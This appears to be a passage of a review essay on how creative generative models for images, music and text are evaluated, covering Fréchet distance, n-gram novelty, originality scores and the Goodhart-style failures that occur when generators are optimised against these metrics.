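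The Fréchet distance does not detect copying, so developers need another way to tell whether a model that fits its corpus is producing new work or copies. Marion and Wu trained models on a few thousand small pictures until the models began to copy them. Even as the output changed from new pictures to copies, its distance to the training images stayed almost equal to its distance to similar images held out of training.

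### Typical works and valued works

A model that fits the wider range without copying will still produce each kind of work about as often as it appears in the corpus. If one song in a hundred in the corpus is outstanding, about one in a hundred of the model's songs should be too.

Psychology gives a reason to expect that outstanding works will not be the most typical. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a system for generating art, draws on the psychologist D. E. Berlyne, who held that novelty, surprise, complexity, ambiguity and puzzlement raise a viewer's arousal. Pleasure rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, a relationship called the Wundt curve. People therefore tend to prefer works that fall between the very typical, which are dull, and the very strange, which are unpleasant.

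This supports the premise, but it also gives artists a reason to stay fairly close to what their audience knows. The composer of frightening music might want to go past the point that listeners find most comfortable.

The Bach grade favours typical works, but not every similarity score does. The Fréchet distance also depends on the spread of a set, so improving it does not necessarily make each piece more ordinary. However, a developer who improves it has no reason to expect a higher proportion of outstanding pieces than the corpus contains.

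How much that matters depends on how people use the model. In *Automating Generative Deep Learning for Artistic Purposes*, Berns, Broad and colleagues (2021) contrast developers, who usually want every random output to be good and typical, with artists, who often generate many outputs and select a few by hand. Suppose one model always writes competent melodies but never a remarkable one, while another writes mostly rubbish but produces a remarkable melody once in fifty attempts. An app that plays the first result needs the competent model, but a composer who can listen to 200 melodies in an afternoon can expect about four remarkable ones from the other. Berns and colleagues add that some artists like the look of outputs from models that have learned their corpus too loosely or too closely.

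Berns and colleagues also say that as a model fits its data better, its works become less novel but more valuable. That follows only if closeness to the corpus counts as value. This may be a fair assumption for a model meant to produce convincing faces, but it is the point in dispute when an artist wants something else.

### Rare needs and the choice of corpus

If 50 of the 10,000 piano pieces in a corpus are frightening, a model that fits the corpus perfectly will write a frightening piece once in 200 attempts on average. A user can request a frightening piece every time, but the model has still had only 50 examples to learn from. It may partly compensate by combining features of other pieces, such as the dissonance of one and the slow tempo of another.

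A similarity score gives developers little reason to fix the problem, because the frightening pieces the composer needs could disappear from the output with almost no effect on the score. Suppose that on the agitation scale used earlier, the ordinary pieces follow the standard bell curve and the frightening ones have the same spread around 3. A model that never writes a frightening piece but is otherwise perfect gets a Fréchet distance of about 0.0007, whereas a model with half the corpus's spread got 0.25.

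But a kind of work is rare only relative to a particular corpus. According to Berns and colleagues, researchers usually keep the corpus fixed and adjust the network, whereas artists more often keep the network fixed and change the corpus. Artists assemble small collections, sometimes entirely from their own archives, and remove works that pull the results in an unwanted direction. They may not care about representing a whole genre. A composer could collect 500 frightening pieces and train a model on them. Frightening music would be typical of that corpus, so similarity to it would be a much better guide to the composer's goal. This doesn't help someone who wants an effect that no existing work achieves, but many unusual needs are less extreme.

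### Emulating an author

The strongest evidence that the right corpus can improve the work comes from literary writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 trained writers with three language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All but one of the writers had completed or were taking a master's degree in creative writing.

Writers and models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Gabriel García Márquez and Sally Rooney. They all received the same instructions: 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage whose content they had to follow. Three writers and all three models emulated each author, which gave 150 pairs of human and AI passages.

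The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, which means they trained the existing model further on a new corpus. They bought each author's complete works and split them into passages, leaving out the one that the model would later emulate. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each passage, and the researchers trained the model to turn the description back into the author's words. This gave another 90 pairs.

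The judges did not know which passages came from a model. They chose which passage in each pair was better written and, with the author's original for comparison, which was closer to the author's style. Three of the 28 writers and five of 131 lay judges assessed each pair, and no writer judged their own work. The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage.

| Judges | Model | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
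|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted only | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges | Prompted only | 56.0% | 47.3% |
| Lay judges | Fine-tuned | 68.9% | 80.0% |

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), experts preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI writing in 62.2 per cent after fine-tuning. The two conditions used different sets of authors, and only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole change. However, the study also compared the conditions author by author, with 516 general readers alongside the 28 expert writers. After fine-tuning, readers chose the AI passage more often for style with 29 of the 30 authors, and for quality with 24.

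That paper also shows that the experts' preference for the quality of the fine-tuned writing was modest. They chose the AI passage 58 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval about 52 to 63 per cent), while general readers chose it for quality 70 per cent of the time. The paper reports the experts' preference as an odds ratio of 1.87. This figure divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it does not mean that experts preferred the AI passage by almost two to one.

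Across the 30 authors, the size of the fine-tuning corpus had almost no correlation with readers' preferences. Replacing a general model guided only by a prompt with one trained on the works it was supposed to resemble did change those preferences. This suggests that, for anyone who wants a particular voice, choosing the right books is more useful than collecting more of them, at least within the range of sizes in the experiment.

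Fine-tuning may have helped by teaching the model the author's voice and by removing habits that experts dislike in AI writing, such as clichés. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, which is evidence that fine-tuning removed such habits. The large gain in stylistic fidelity suggests that the model also learned the voice. Fine-tuning a model on another author's novels would help to separate these effects, since it might remove the clichés without teaching the right voice.

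The experiment favours imitation partly because of its task. When the goal is to sound like Sally Rooney, similarity to her books is nearly the goal itself. The result for quality is more informative, because the task did not guarantee that a closer imitation would be better written. But the real author had already decided what the passage would contain. For example, the summary for an Ottessa Moshfegh passage specifies that the narrator repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks and responds to a falling woman with unsettling admiration, a response that a writer starting from nothing would have to invent.

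Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that passages of up to 450 words may not reflect plot, character development or structure. They defend the length by arguing that it isolates the voice and quality a writer must sustain throughout a longer work. But these passages don't test whether a model can sustain them, or find a voice that no author has used before. The human writers were also imitating other authors, so the results do not compare the model with the writers' own best work. The judges also did not choose between the AI passages and the imitated authors' originals, which they might have recognised or found online.

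Imitation can be useful even to someone who wants an original voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon point out that it was central to the teaching of classical rhetoric, and that the novelist George Saunders says creative writing students arrive imitating other writers. Benjamin Nugent spent much of his twenties imitating Saunders. For these writers, imitation was a stage in their training, and those who never moved past it would have scored highest on a measure of resemblance alone.

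Fine-tuning on books also brings back the risk of copying. The fine-tuned passages in the experiment overlapped little with the originals, but Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that models fine-tuned on novels can reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books word for word.

### When the standard changes

Choosing a better corpus works when good examples already exist, but it is less help to an artist whose work will change what people consider good. Elgammal and colleagues explain such changes using a theory from the psychologist Colin Martindale. In his theory, audiences get used to a style, and works that once excited them become dull. Artists then make their work more arousing, but only by as much as they need to, because too large a step would put people off. When a style offers no further ways to do this, artists break with it.

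If Martindale is right, any fixed corpus becomes a worse standard over time. A collection of French painting from 1860 would make an early Impressionist picture look like an error. Today Impressionism is the largest style in the collection that Elgammal and colleagues used, with 13,060 of 75,753 paintings. Updating the corpus corrects the standard, but only after people have accepted the new style. But most commissions don't depend on such a change. The composer who needs fifteen seconds of fear can succeed by existing standards.

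*Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which an AI produces an artwork without having encountered anything similar, and nobody sees it for 20 years. Then an artist independently makes an identical piece and becomes known for it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI's piece was creative. Evaluators who compared it with the art of its own time might have dismissed it. But only the artist's piece changed what other people valued, and if a model produced such a work among thousands of failures, people would still have to work out which one to keep.

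The same paper argues that fitting existing work could be enough for creativity if models learned how the conditions of a work's making lead to the work. Most training uses finished works, but Wang and colleagues propose training on works together with those conditions, such as the artist's education, circumstances and working process. Given the biography of an imaginary artist, the model could then produce what such a person might have made, and in effect become a new creator. The fine-tuning experiments did a little of this by pairing each passage with a description, but the description covered the passage's content, not why the author wrote it.

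To make the claim precise, Wang and colleagues define success as passing for a creator. An evaluator gives the model partial information about each of n real creators, withholding their works, and judges whether its output could be theirs. Let E be the share of creators for whom the model fails. If

n ≥ ln(1/t) / (2(δ − E)²)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − t, the model will pass for at least a share 1 − δ of new creators from the same population. Suppose it fails for 5 per cent of the creators in the test, and the developer wants 95 per cent confidence that it would fail for no more than 10 per cent of new ones. The formula requires 600 creators, and none of them should have been part of the model's training.

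This guarantee is weakest for the artists who matter most to the argument about changing standards. If one painter in a hundred breaks with the existing style, a model could fail for all of them and still stay within the 10 per cent. The formula also applies only if new creators come from the same population as those in the test, which may not be true once the art world has changed. Wang and colleagues leave open whether there are enough records of how artists worked, and whether a model could learn from them.

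### Early attempts to reward departure

A developer can also reward a model directly for departing from known styles. The best-known early attempt is the Creative Adversarial Network (CAN), which Elgammal and colleagues built in 2017. It is now mainly of historical interest because it modified an older kind of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which makes pictures, against a discriminator, which classifies pictures as generated or taken from the corpus. Training rewards the generator only for making pictures that the discriminator mistakes for corpus pictures, so it pushes the generator only toward resembling the corpus.

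In CAN, the discriminator also learned to sort paintings into 25 styles, such as Baroque, Cubism and Pop Art. The generator received two opposing signals. It did better when the discriminator accepted a picture as art, and worse when the discriminator could tell which style the picture belonged to. For K styles with estimated probabilities p₁ to p_K, the penalty was

−Σ [ (1/K) log p_k + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − p_k) ]

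With only two styles, the generator's penalty for recognizable style is 1.39 when the discriminator finds them equally likely and 4.62 when it is 99 per cent sure of one. The generator therefore had a strong incentive to make pictures that looked like art but fitted no known style. Elgammal and colleagues intended this as a version of Martindale's idea of a small step away from the familiar.

The pictures were mostly abstract. In an online test, viewers attributed 75 per cent of them to a human artist, against 65 per cent for an ordinary GAN with the same resolution. They rated CAN's pictures slightly more novel (3.27 out of 5, against 3.08) but liked the two sets about equally. Only 48 per cent of responses attributed paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair to an artist, but the researchers had weakened this comparison by leaving out paintings with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, which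 would have suggested a human artist. Each picture received only ten responses. Elgammal and colleagues also note that a system which copied human art perfectly would score even higher on this question.

In another test, 21 people rated how far each picture seemed to communicate with them. CAN's pictures averaged 2.7 out of 5, and a set of Abstract Expressionist paintings averaged 2.4. The raters were not asked what the pictures communicated. CAN had no expressive goal, since its generator started from random numbers and its reward depended only on art and style. A picture can also be hard to classify because it has few distinctive features, so the style penalty does not guarantee novelty.

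In *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, Chutaux (2026) trained an ordinary GAN on eighteenth-century European paintings, and its output stayed close to them. A creative variant that also received sentences from the period's European literature drifted towards abstract shapes. Chutaux reports no measurements, and the cause of the drift is unclear because the two systems differed in several ways.

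Berns and colleagues describe several ways artists make a model's output depart from its corpus without an explicit reward for doing so. An artist can train a model on one collection, continue training on another and stop when the output blends the two, or exchange layers between two trained models. Network bending inserts filters into a trained model to alter particular features of its pictures. Artists judge the results by eye, and stop or adjust the process when they see something they want to keep.

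## Does distance from the corpus measure originality?

Scoring distance from the corpus addresses originality but ignores effectiveness, the other half of the standard definition of creativity. A developer could turn to such a score if resemblance to a corpus is often a poor guide to creative success, since a computer can check whether a phrase already exists without asking anyone's opinion. But people may not want to read a phrase just because it is new.

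### Counting new word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in a reference corpus. Suppose the corpus contains only "The old house was asleep" and "The sea was calm", and a model writes "The old sea was asleep". All five words occur in the corpus. Of the four pairs of neighbouring words, only "old sea" is new, so the novelty is 25 per cent for n = 2. None of its three-word sequences occurs in the corpus, so the novelty is 100 per cent for n = 3.

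The choice of n, the number of words in each sequence, matters a great deal because almost all long sequences are new. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used sequences of 5 to 12 words to compare ways of getting varied writing from language models. Three of the methods scored close to 100 per cent in most comparisons, so the measure barely separated them.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine many lengths in one score, the Creativity Index. It measures how much of a text nobody could rebuild by piecing together fragments of existing web pages. For a minimum fragment length L, a program finds every fragment of at least L words that occurs in the corpus. The L-uniqueness is the share of the text's words that none of these fragments covers, and the index adds up the results for increasing lengths:

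Creativity Index = uniqueness(L) + uniqueness(L + 1) + uniqueness(L + 2) + …

In the example, with a minimum fragment length of two words, the uniqueness is 0 because the fragments "the old", "sea was" and "was asleep" cover every word. With a minimum of three, it is 1 because no fragment that long occurs in the corpus. The index over these two lengths is 1. In practice, the index starts with longer fragments, such as five words.

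Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents. If a fragment occurs in the corpus, the same fragment without its first word does too, so their program can carry each match forward as it moves through the text. This makes the search practical, because the program needs at most two lookups per word. It can also accept close paraphrases as matches.

When only exact matches were counted, the index was 52 per cent higher for professional authors' fiction than for fiction by language models of the time. The gap was 31 per cent for poetry and 115 per cent for speeches. Classic literature scored 22 per cent higher than popular young-adult fiction. Lu and colleagues suggest that the classics' richer language and more inventive technique may explain this, but old-fashioned wording, which is presumably rarer on the web, could have the same effect.

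Text already in the corpus scores zero, so the researchers had to remove copies and quotations of the older human works from it before scoring those works. Otherwise, the most admired and most quoted books would have looked the least original.

### Copied passages in music

For music, a researcher can find the longest run of notes in each generated piece that also occurs in the training set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (Ji, Luo and Yang, 2020) describes plotting these lengths as a histogram, which shows whether long copies are common or confined to a few pieces. But the lengths are hard to interpret alone, because composers in the same style share scales, cadences and accompaniment patterns.

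*A Good Algorithm Does Not Steal* (Yin, Reuben and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed an originality report, which first measures how much human composers borrow from themselves and each other. The method treats each note as a point with a time and a pitch. To compare two excerpts, it shifts one in time and pitch so that as many notes as possible coincide, then divides the number of coinciding notes by the number of notes in the larger excerpt. For example, one bar of Mozart and one of Haydn share 15 notes out of 19, a similarity of 0.79. An excerpt's originality is 1 minus its highest similarity to anything in the corpus, so the Mozart bar could score at most 0.21 against a corpus that contained the Haydn.

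The corpus was 71 string quartet movements by Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven. Four-bar excerpts from seven of the movements had an average originality of 0.70 relative to the other 64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 0.73). The researchers then trained two models on those 64 movements. The average originality of pieces by Music Transformer, a neural network, stayed below this interval throughout. The average for MAIA Markov, an older kind of statistical model, stayed within it.

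A low originality score did not always mean plagiarism. At the point where developers would normally stop training Music Transformer, most of its least original excerpts just repeated one note, as Classical quartets often do. After much more training, it produced a passage that scored only 0.10 for originality relative to a Beethoven quartet. Scores stayed fairly flat between these two points, even though the copying became more distinctive, because the method counts a shared repeated note the same as a shared note from a memorable theme.

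High scores are ambiguous too. Borowiecki and Mauri (2023), in *Originality, influence and success*, found that composers with more original themes tended to have more influence on later composers and more success with present-day audiences. But the researchers' randomly generated compositions also scored highly, presumably because composers had discarded most of their bad ideas before anyone could measure them, while the random program didn't filter its output. So a score that correlates with success among composers can still be a bad target for a generator.

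### What expert writers marked

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether expert writers find new word sequences creative. They took 50 passages of about 400 words each from New Yorker fiction. The language models OLMo and OLMo-2 each wrote counterparts to 25 of these passages from one-sentence summaries. Both models' training corpora are public, so the researchers could compare the passages with the text the models had learned from.

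Twenty-six professional writers read the passages closely. The researchers had split the text at punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. Three writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, fitted the passage, and was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or otherwise original. An expression counted as creative if a writer answered yes to all three. Writers could also mark creative expressions that the researchers had not highlighted. The study and a small follow-up on newer models produced 8,618 annotations of 2,783 highlighted expressions.

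The researchers measured n-gram novelty as perplexity, calculating each word's probability from counts in the training corpus. For each word, their program finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the corpus and checks how often the word follows it there. Words that rarely follow that run raise the perplexity.

An increase of one standard deviation in novelty was associated with nearly double the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative (odds ratio 1.96). Yet writers judged expressions in the most novel quarter not creative about 91 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of those expressions were not judged creative by any writer. Selecting for high novelty would also miss many successes, since a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty.

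Creative expressions were rare, which makes the 91 per cent figure look worse than it is. Writers rated only 7 per cent of the highlighted expressions novel, and the analysis added many that nobody had highlighted, so perhaps 5 per cent of all judgements were "creative". At that rate, 80 per cent of the top quarter would be uncreative even with a perfect measure, and 95 per cent with a random one. At 91 per cent, n-gram novelty did better than chance but was much closer to chance than to a perfect measure.

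The writers' disagreements also limited how well any score could do. The published agreement figure for novelty means two writers gave the same answer about 89 per cent of the time. But two people who each picked 7 per cent of the expressions at random to call novel would agree 87 per cent of the time.

Saakyan and colleagues then took the expressions that made sense on their own and examined whether they fit the passage, which they call pragmaticality. In the models' writing, more novel expressions were less likely to fit, but novelty made no difference in the human writing. The table gives the chance of a poor fit for a typical writer and passage, calculated from their published statistical model.

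| Source | At average novelty | Two standard deviations higher |
|---|---|---|
| New Yorker fiction | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| OLMo | 8.1% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 1.3% | 3.2% |

OLMo-2, the larger and newer of the two models, was slightly better than the human authors at fitting ordinary expressions into a passage and worse at fitting very unusual ones. The absolute differences are small, but a generator that developers push towards novelty would produce more of the unusual expressions that don't fit.

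The follow-up used five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, which were leading models in 2025. The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative were about half as high for the models' writing as for human writing. More novel expressions again seemed to fit less well, but the sample was too small to establish this, and the models' training data is private.

The same researchers found that the Creativity Index predicted experts' preferences in another collection of passages. Each pair contained two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a model, so the index may have worked partly by identifying the human text. The index barely correlated with readers' creativity ratings of the short stories that Tutone and colleagues collected.

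### New because it is wrong

Most possible word sequences are new, and most of them are useless. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ sequences of five words. OLMo-2's training corpus contains 4.2 trillion words and parts of words, so it can include at most about one in 24 million of those sequences. A program that picks words at random will therefore almost always get a high score for novelty.

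Small mistakes have the same effect. If the model in the earlier example had written "The old was sea asleep", three of the four pairs would have been new instead of one, and the Creativity Index over the same two lengths would have risen from 1 to 1.6. Mixed metaphors and contradictions also produce unusual sequences. A writer judged that one of GPT-5's highly novel expressions, "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", did not fit the passage.

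Developers can produce this kind of novelty by changing a setting such as temperature, which controls how often a language model chooses unlikely words. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) tested temperature and similar settings on GPT-2 and other early models. Every change that made the text more novel also made it worse.

Ordinary words can also be creative because of where they appear. In one New Yorker passage, an uneventful account of a date leads up to "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen". The expression has very low n-gram novelty, but a writer judged it creative because of the surprising turn. Checking whether five-word sequences already exist elsewhere can't detect this surprise, because it depends on what the passage led the reader to expect.

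Such scores also largely fail to capture plot and setting. *GENIE* (2026) took 100 stories by language models and had another model edit them. Some edits changed a single feature, such as the plot, setting or point of view, while others only paraphrased the story. Paraphrasing raised the Creativity Index by 1.29 standard deviations, more than changing the plot did (0.93).

*GENIE* proposes comparing stories by their answers to questions about their content, such as where they take place. This measure changed by only 0.03 after a paraphrase but rose by 0.38 to 1.01 after the other edits. That suits someone who wants new plots, but a poet may care most about the wording. The measure also deliberately excludes quality, and the researchers had to discard incoherent stories because these can look highly novel.

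### Combining novelty with quality

An obvious repair is to require quality as well. Padmakumar, Chen and Pan (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine the share of new n-grams, o, with a quality score for the task, q, by taking their harmonic mean:

2 × o × q / (o + q)

A text with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both gets 0.5. An ordinary average would rate them equally. On story completion, poetry and creative uses of tools, changing how a model generated text could improve the combined score, but it raised novelty at the expense of quality. Larger models and further training after the initial phase improved the trade-off between the two.

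*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses a threshold instead. Models respond to a cue with a list of words, and the list's novelty counts only if the words suit the cue significantly better than a random baseline. More basic models scored high on novelty but gave the least appropriate answers. Both methods prevent nonsense from scoring well, but they are only as reliable as their measure of quality or fit.

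### Detecting copies

Lerch and colleagues distinguish three meanings of originality in generated music: absence of plagiarism, variety among the pieces, and creativity. Distance scores are most useful for detecting plagiarism. A long, distinctive match with an existing work is unlikely to be a coincidence, however good the piece is. A composer can use the scores to reject copies and then judge the remaining pieces on other grounds.

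A search for matches can also show how concentrated the borrowing is. Lu and colleagues searched for fragments of at least five words, including close paraphrases, and could match half the words of a typical machine text using 13 web documents, compared with 41 for a human text. These matches do not prove that a model memorised any particular document, because the same fragment may occur in many places.

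A copy of a work that is missing from the reference corpus will look original. This is a serious problem for commercial models, whose training data is largely private. Lu and colleagues expected GPT-4's index to be inflated for this reason, so they compared its fiction with text written by three other models that had probably learned from similar material. Human fiction then had an index 30 per cent higher than GPT-4's. Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet point out in *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) that a music system may also reinvent a piece outside its corpus. A check against the training set would not find the piece, although a listener might recognise it.

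Paraphrase can hide copying too. Someone who rewords every sentence of a story keeps its plot but removes the exact matches. Similarly, a melody with added ornaments or slightly uneven timing may sound like the original even though few of its notes match exactly. Accepting near matches helps, but a looser rule also flags more coincidences.

Recordings are harder to check for copying than scores because they do not come with a list of notes. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024) introduced MiRA, a tool that applies audio similarity measures directly to the sound to check for copied training data. However, *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) reports that understanding of how to evaluate replication objectively is still limited.

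## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

A score that roughly matches people's judgments may be good enough for comparing finished models and still fail as a training target, because the developer searches much harder for high-scoring outputs during training. Choosing among a few models involves little searching, picking the best of a hundred pictures involves more, and training on the score for thousands of steps involves far more.

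Choosing a model by its score can go wrong even with only seven candidates. A developer who used Huang and colleagues' MAD to choose among their seven music generators would have picked Stable Audio Open, which listeners ranked fifth. This is a regressional Goodhart effect, because error helped raise the winner's score.

### Picking the best of many pictures

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make about 96 pictures for each of 200 prompts, and kept the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. They repeated this with several scores, including one that predicts how attractive people will find a picture and another, CLIPScore, that estimates how well the picture fits its prompt. An LLM judge then marked the chosen pictures out of 100 for five qualities, including originality and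 emotional resonance.

| Picture chosen by | Attractiveness | Fit to prompt | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.3 |
| Attractiveness | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.0 |
| Fit to prompt | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.2 |
| Average rank on three scores | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.2 |

Choosing pictures by either attractiveness or fit to the prompt slightly worsened the other. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking" and suggest that the attractiveness score favours highly stylised pictures that stray from what the user asked for. The LLM judge's marks still rose in every case, and rose most when the researchers combined the two scores with ImageReward, perhaps because the three scores are not all wrong in the same ways.

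Selection can also reduce variety. When Ma and colleagues kept the ImageNet pictures that a classifier recognised most confidently, the pictures became more alike. The classifier rates each picture separately, so its score does not fall when a hundred pictures of dogs all show the same pose. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) also describes verifier hacking when selecting the best of 195 pictures. It reports the least hacking with ImageReward and a larger vision-language model.

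Selection can do only limited harm. Suppose a generator produces an ugly but high-scoring picture once in a million attempts. That picture can be selected only if it is among the candidates, so choosing from 96 raises its frequency to at most 96 in a million, or about one in 10,000. Training has no such limit, because it changes the generator itself and could make the ugly picture the usual output. Ma and colleagues note that their selected pictures stayed within what the generator had already learned. They add that extensive training on similar scores can reduce a generator's output to a single high-scoring kind of picture.

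The same limit applies to the benefits of training. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared selection with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Training helped because the reward was close to the goal. An object detector checked whether each picture contained the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. For prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a single picture from the trained model was correct 92 per cent of the time. People who looked through eight pictures from the original model found a correct one for only 52 per cent of these prompts.

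But the size of the gain depended on the judge. For each of the 398 prompts, Bhatnagar had a vision-language model pick the best of 16 pictures from the original model, then compared it with one picture from the trained model. Human judges rated the picked pictures correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the trained model's. The gap was almost twice as large with a detector similar to the training reward, and there was no gap with a vision-language model similar to the picker. The detector missed more of the original model's correct pictures, and the vision-language model accepted more of the picker's mistakes. A developer who optimises one score and evaluates the result with a similar one is therefore likely to overstate the improvement.

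### Noise that scores better than photographs

In *What FID Hides* (August 2026), Chen optimised images directly, without a generator. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and computed their embeddings with Inception, the network used for FID. Chen then adjusted the pixels in small steps to bring the mean and covariance of the embeddings closer to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The finished images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs.

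The mathematics allows this for the same reason that the model writing only at −1 and +1 got a perfect score. That construction works in any number of dimensions:

1. Take a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings and find perpendicular directions along which its values are uncorrelated.
2. For each direction, toss a coin and place the new embedding exactly one standard deviation above or below the mean.
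3. Repeat this for every new embedding.

The mean and standard deviation in each direction stay the same, and independent coin tosses add no correlations. The Fréchet distance to the original distribution is therefore zero, although none of the new embeddings lies near the centre. If the original distribution is not normal, a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is also at distance zero from it. So for every distribution with any spread, there is a different distribution that gives an FID of zero.

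This proves that suitable embeddings exist, but not that any images produce them. But Chen's program had a lot of freedom to find such images, because 512 colour images of this size contain about 6.3 million adjustable values, while the mean and covariance of 2,048-number embeddings contain only about 2.1 million.

The noise images also had an advantage over the held-out photographs, because Chen tuned them on the same reference set used to score them, which let them match its accidental features. Such features have a large effect in small samples. In another of Chen's tests, the FID between two sets of real images fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images per set to 1.99 with 25,000. At the larger size, a deliberately different distribution with the right mean and covariance scored 2.00. The fairest conclusion is that FID cannot distinguish such an imitation from real images, not that it inherently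 gives the imitation a better score.

KID, a kernel distance often used alongside FID, also gave the noise a slightly better value than the photographs. It compares averages of products of up to three embedding numbers, so it can detect some differences that FID cannot, but it did not detect this one. Chen's own test, ZID, did. It measures how similar the images are within each set, using three definitions of similarity, and checks whether the result would be unusual if the labels "real" and "generated" were assigned at random. The noise scored 17.2, higher than any of 499 random relabellings, while the held-out photographs scored an unremarkable 0.86. Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the optimised images again scored better than real ones on FID (31.1 against 76.0).

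This is an extremal Goodhart effect, because optimisation produced pictures outside the range where a low FID usually goes with recognisable content. ZID closes this particular loophole but still measures how much the output differs from a corpus.

### The Fréchet distance as a training target

Chen's experiment does not show what happens when developers train a real generator on FID. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, did this on a large scale. The main obstacle was that a reliable distance needs tens of thousands of pictures, while one training step can handle only about a thousand. They solved it by keeping running averages of the embeddings' statistics. For the mean, each step calculates

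new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × mean of the current pictures

A similar running average tracks the covariance. The program computes the Fréchet distance from these averages, but uses only the current pictures to calculate how to adjust the generator. Training a small generator with the running averages improved its FID from 3.31 to 0.81, while training without them worsened it to 3.84.

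The best models reached an FID of 0.72 while producing each picture in a single step. Some models had originally needed many steps. One of these, when limited to a single step, had an FID of about 292 before the further training and 0.77 afterwards. Real photographs held out of the ImageNet training set score 1.68, so by FID the generated pictures are closer to the training photographs than the held-out photographs are. In a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, people preferred pictures from the further-trained models to those from the original models, but still preferred real photographs to pictures from the best generator.

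Yang and colleagues also replaced Inception with newer networks during training. To compare the results, they measured the Fréchet distance with six networks. They divided each distance by the distance for held-out real photographs and averaged the six ratios, so real photographs score 1.

| Small generator trained with | FID | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
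| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Training with SigLIP2, a network that matches images with text, made the generator more than twice as bad by FID. But it was much better than the version trained with Inception by the average ratio. Part of that advantage comes from including SigLIP2 in the average, but its ratio was also about half the Inception version's on CLIP, which neither version used in training. Yang and colleagues judged that the versions trained with newer networks produced objects with better structure, and that the version with the best FID did not produce the best pictures. They based this on their own inspection of samples, because the votes covered only further-trained models that used all three networks in the last row.

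More aggressive training clearly damaged the pictures. As a stress test, Yang and colleagues made the training steps 100 times larger and also optimised the Inception Score, which rewards pictures that the Inception classifier recognises confidently and that cover many categories. The Inception Score reached 660, against 232 for real photographs, and FID was 2.09, still better than before training. But the pictures had unnatural colours and visible defects, and the average ratio rose to 50.66. This is another extremal effect, because moderate optimisation of FID had improved the pictures, while much stronger optimisation of the Inception-based scores made them worse.

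### A comparison that changes during training

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call such failures "Fréchet hacking". To demonstrate one, they left a trained generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures. The pattern was clearly visible and made the pictures worse, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Better pictures tend to lower FID, but a change that doesn't improve the pictures can lower it too.

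Ordinary training can cause a similar conflict. As one generator trained on the Inception distance from 50,000 to 75,000 steps, that distance improved by 29.4 per cent, but its CLIP distance worsened by 8.5 per cent. Gao and colleagues blame the use of a fixed network. If a defect barely changes Inception's embeddings, the training signal to remove it is weak, however long training continues.

Their remedy adds a comparison network that changes during training. The generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distance between real and generated pictures, and the comparison network learns to increase it. If the generated pictures have a texture that real ones lack, the comparison network can learn embeddings in which that texture increases the distance, and the generator can then reduce the distance by removing the texture. The arrangement resembles a GAN, except that the second network produces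 embeddings instead of classifying each picture as real or generated.

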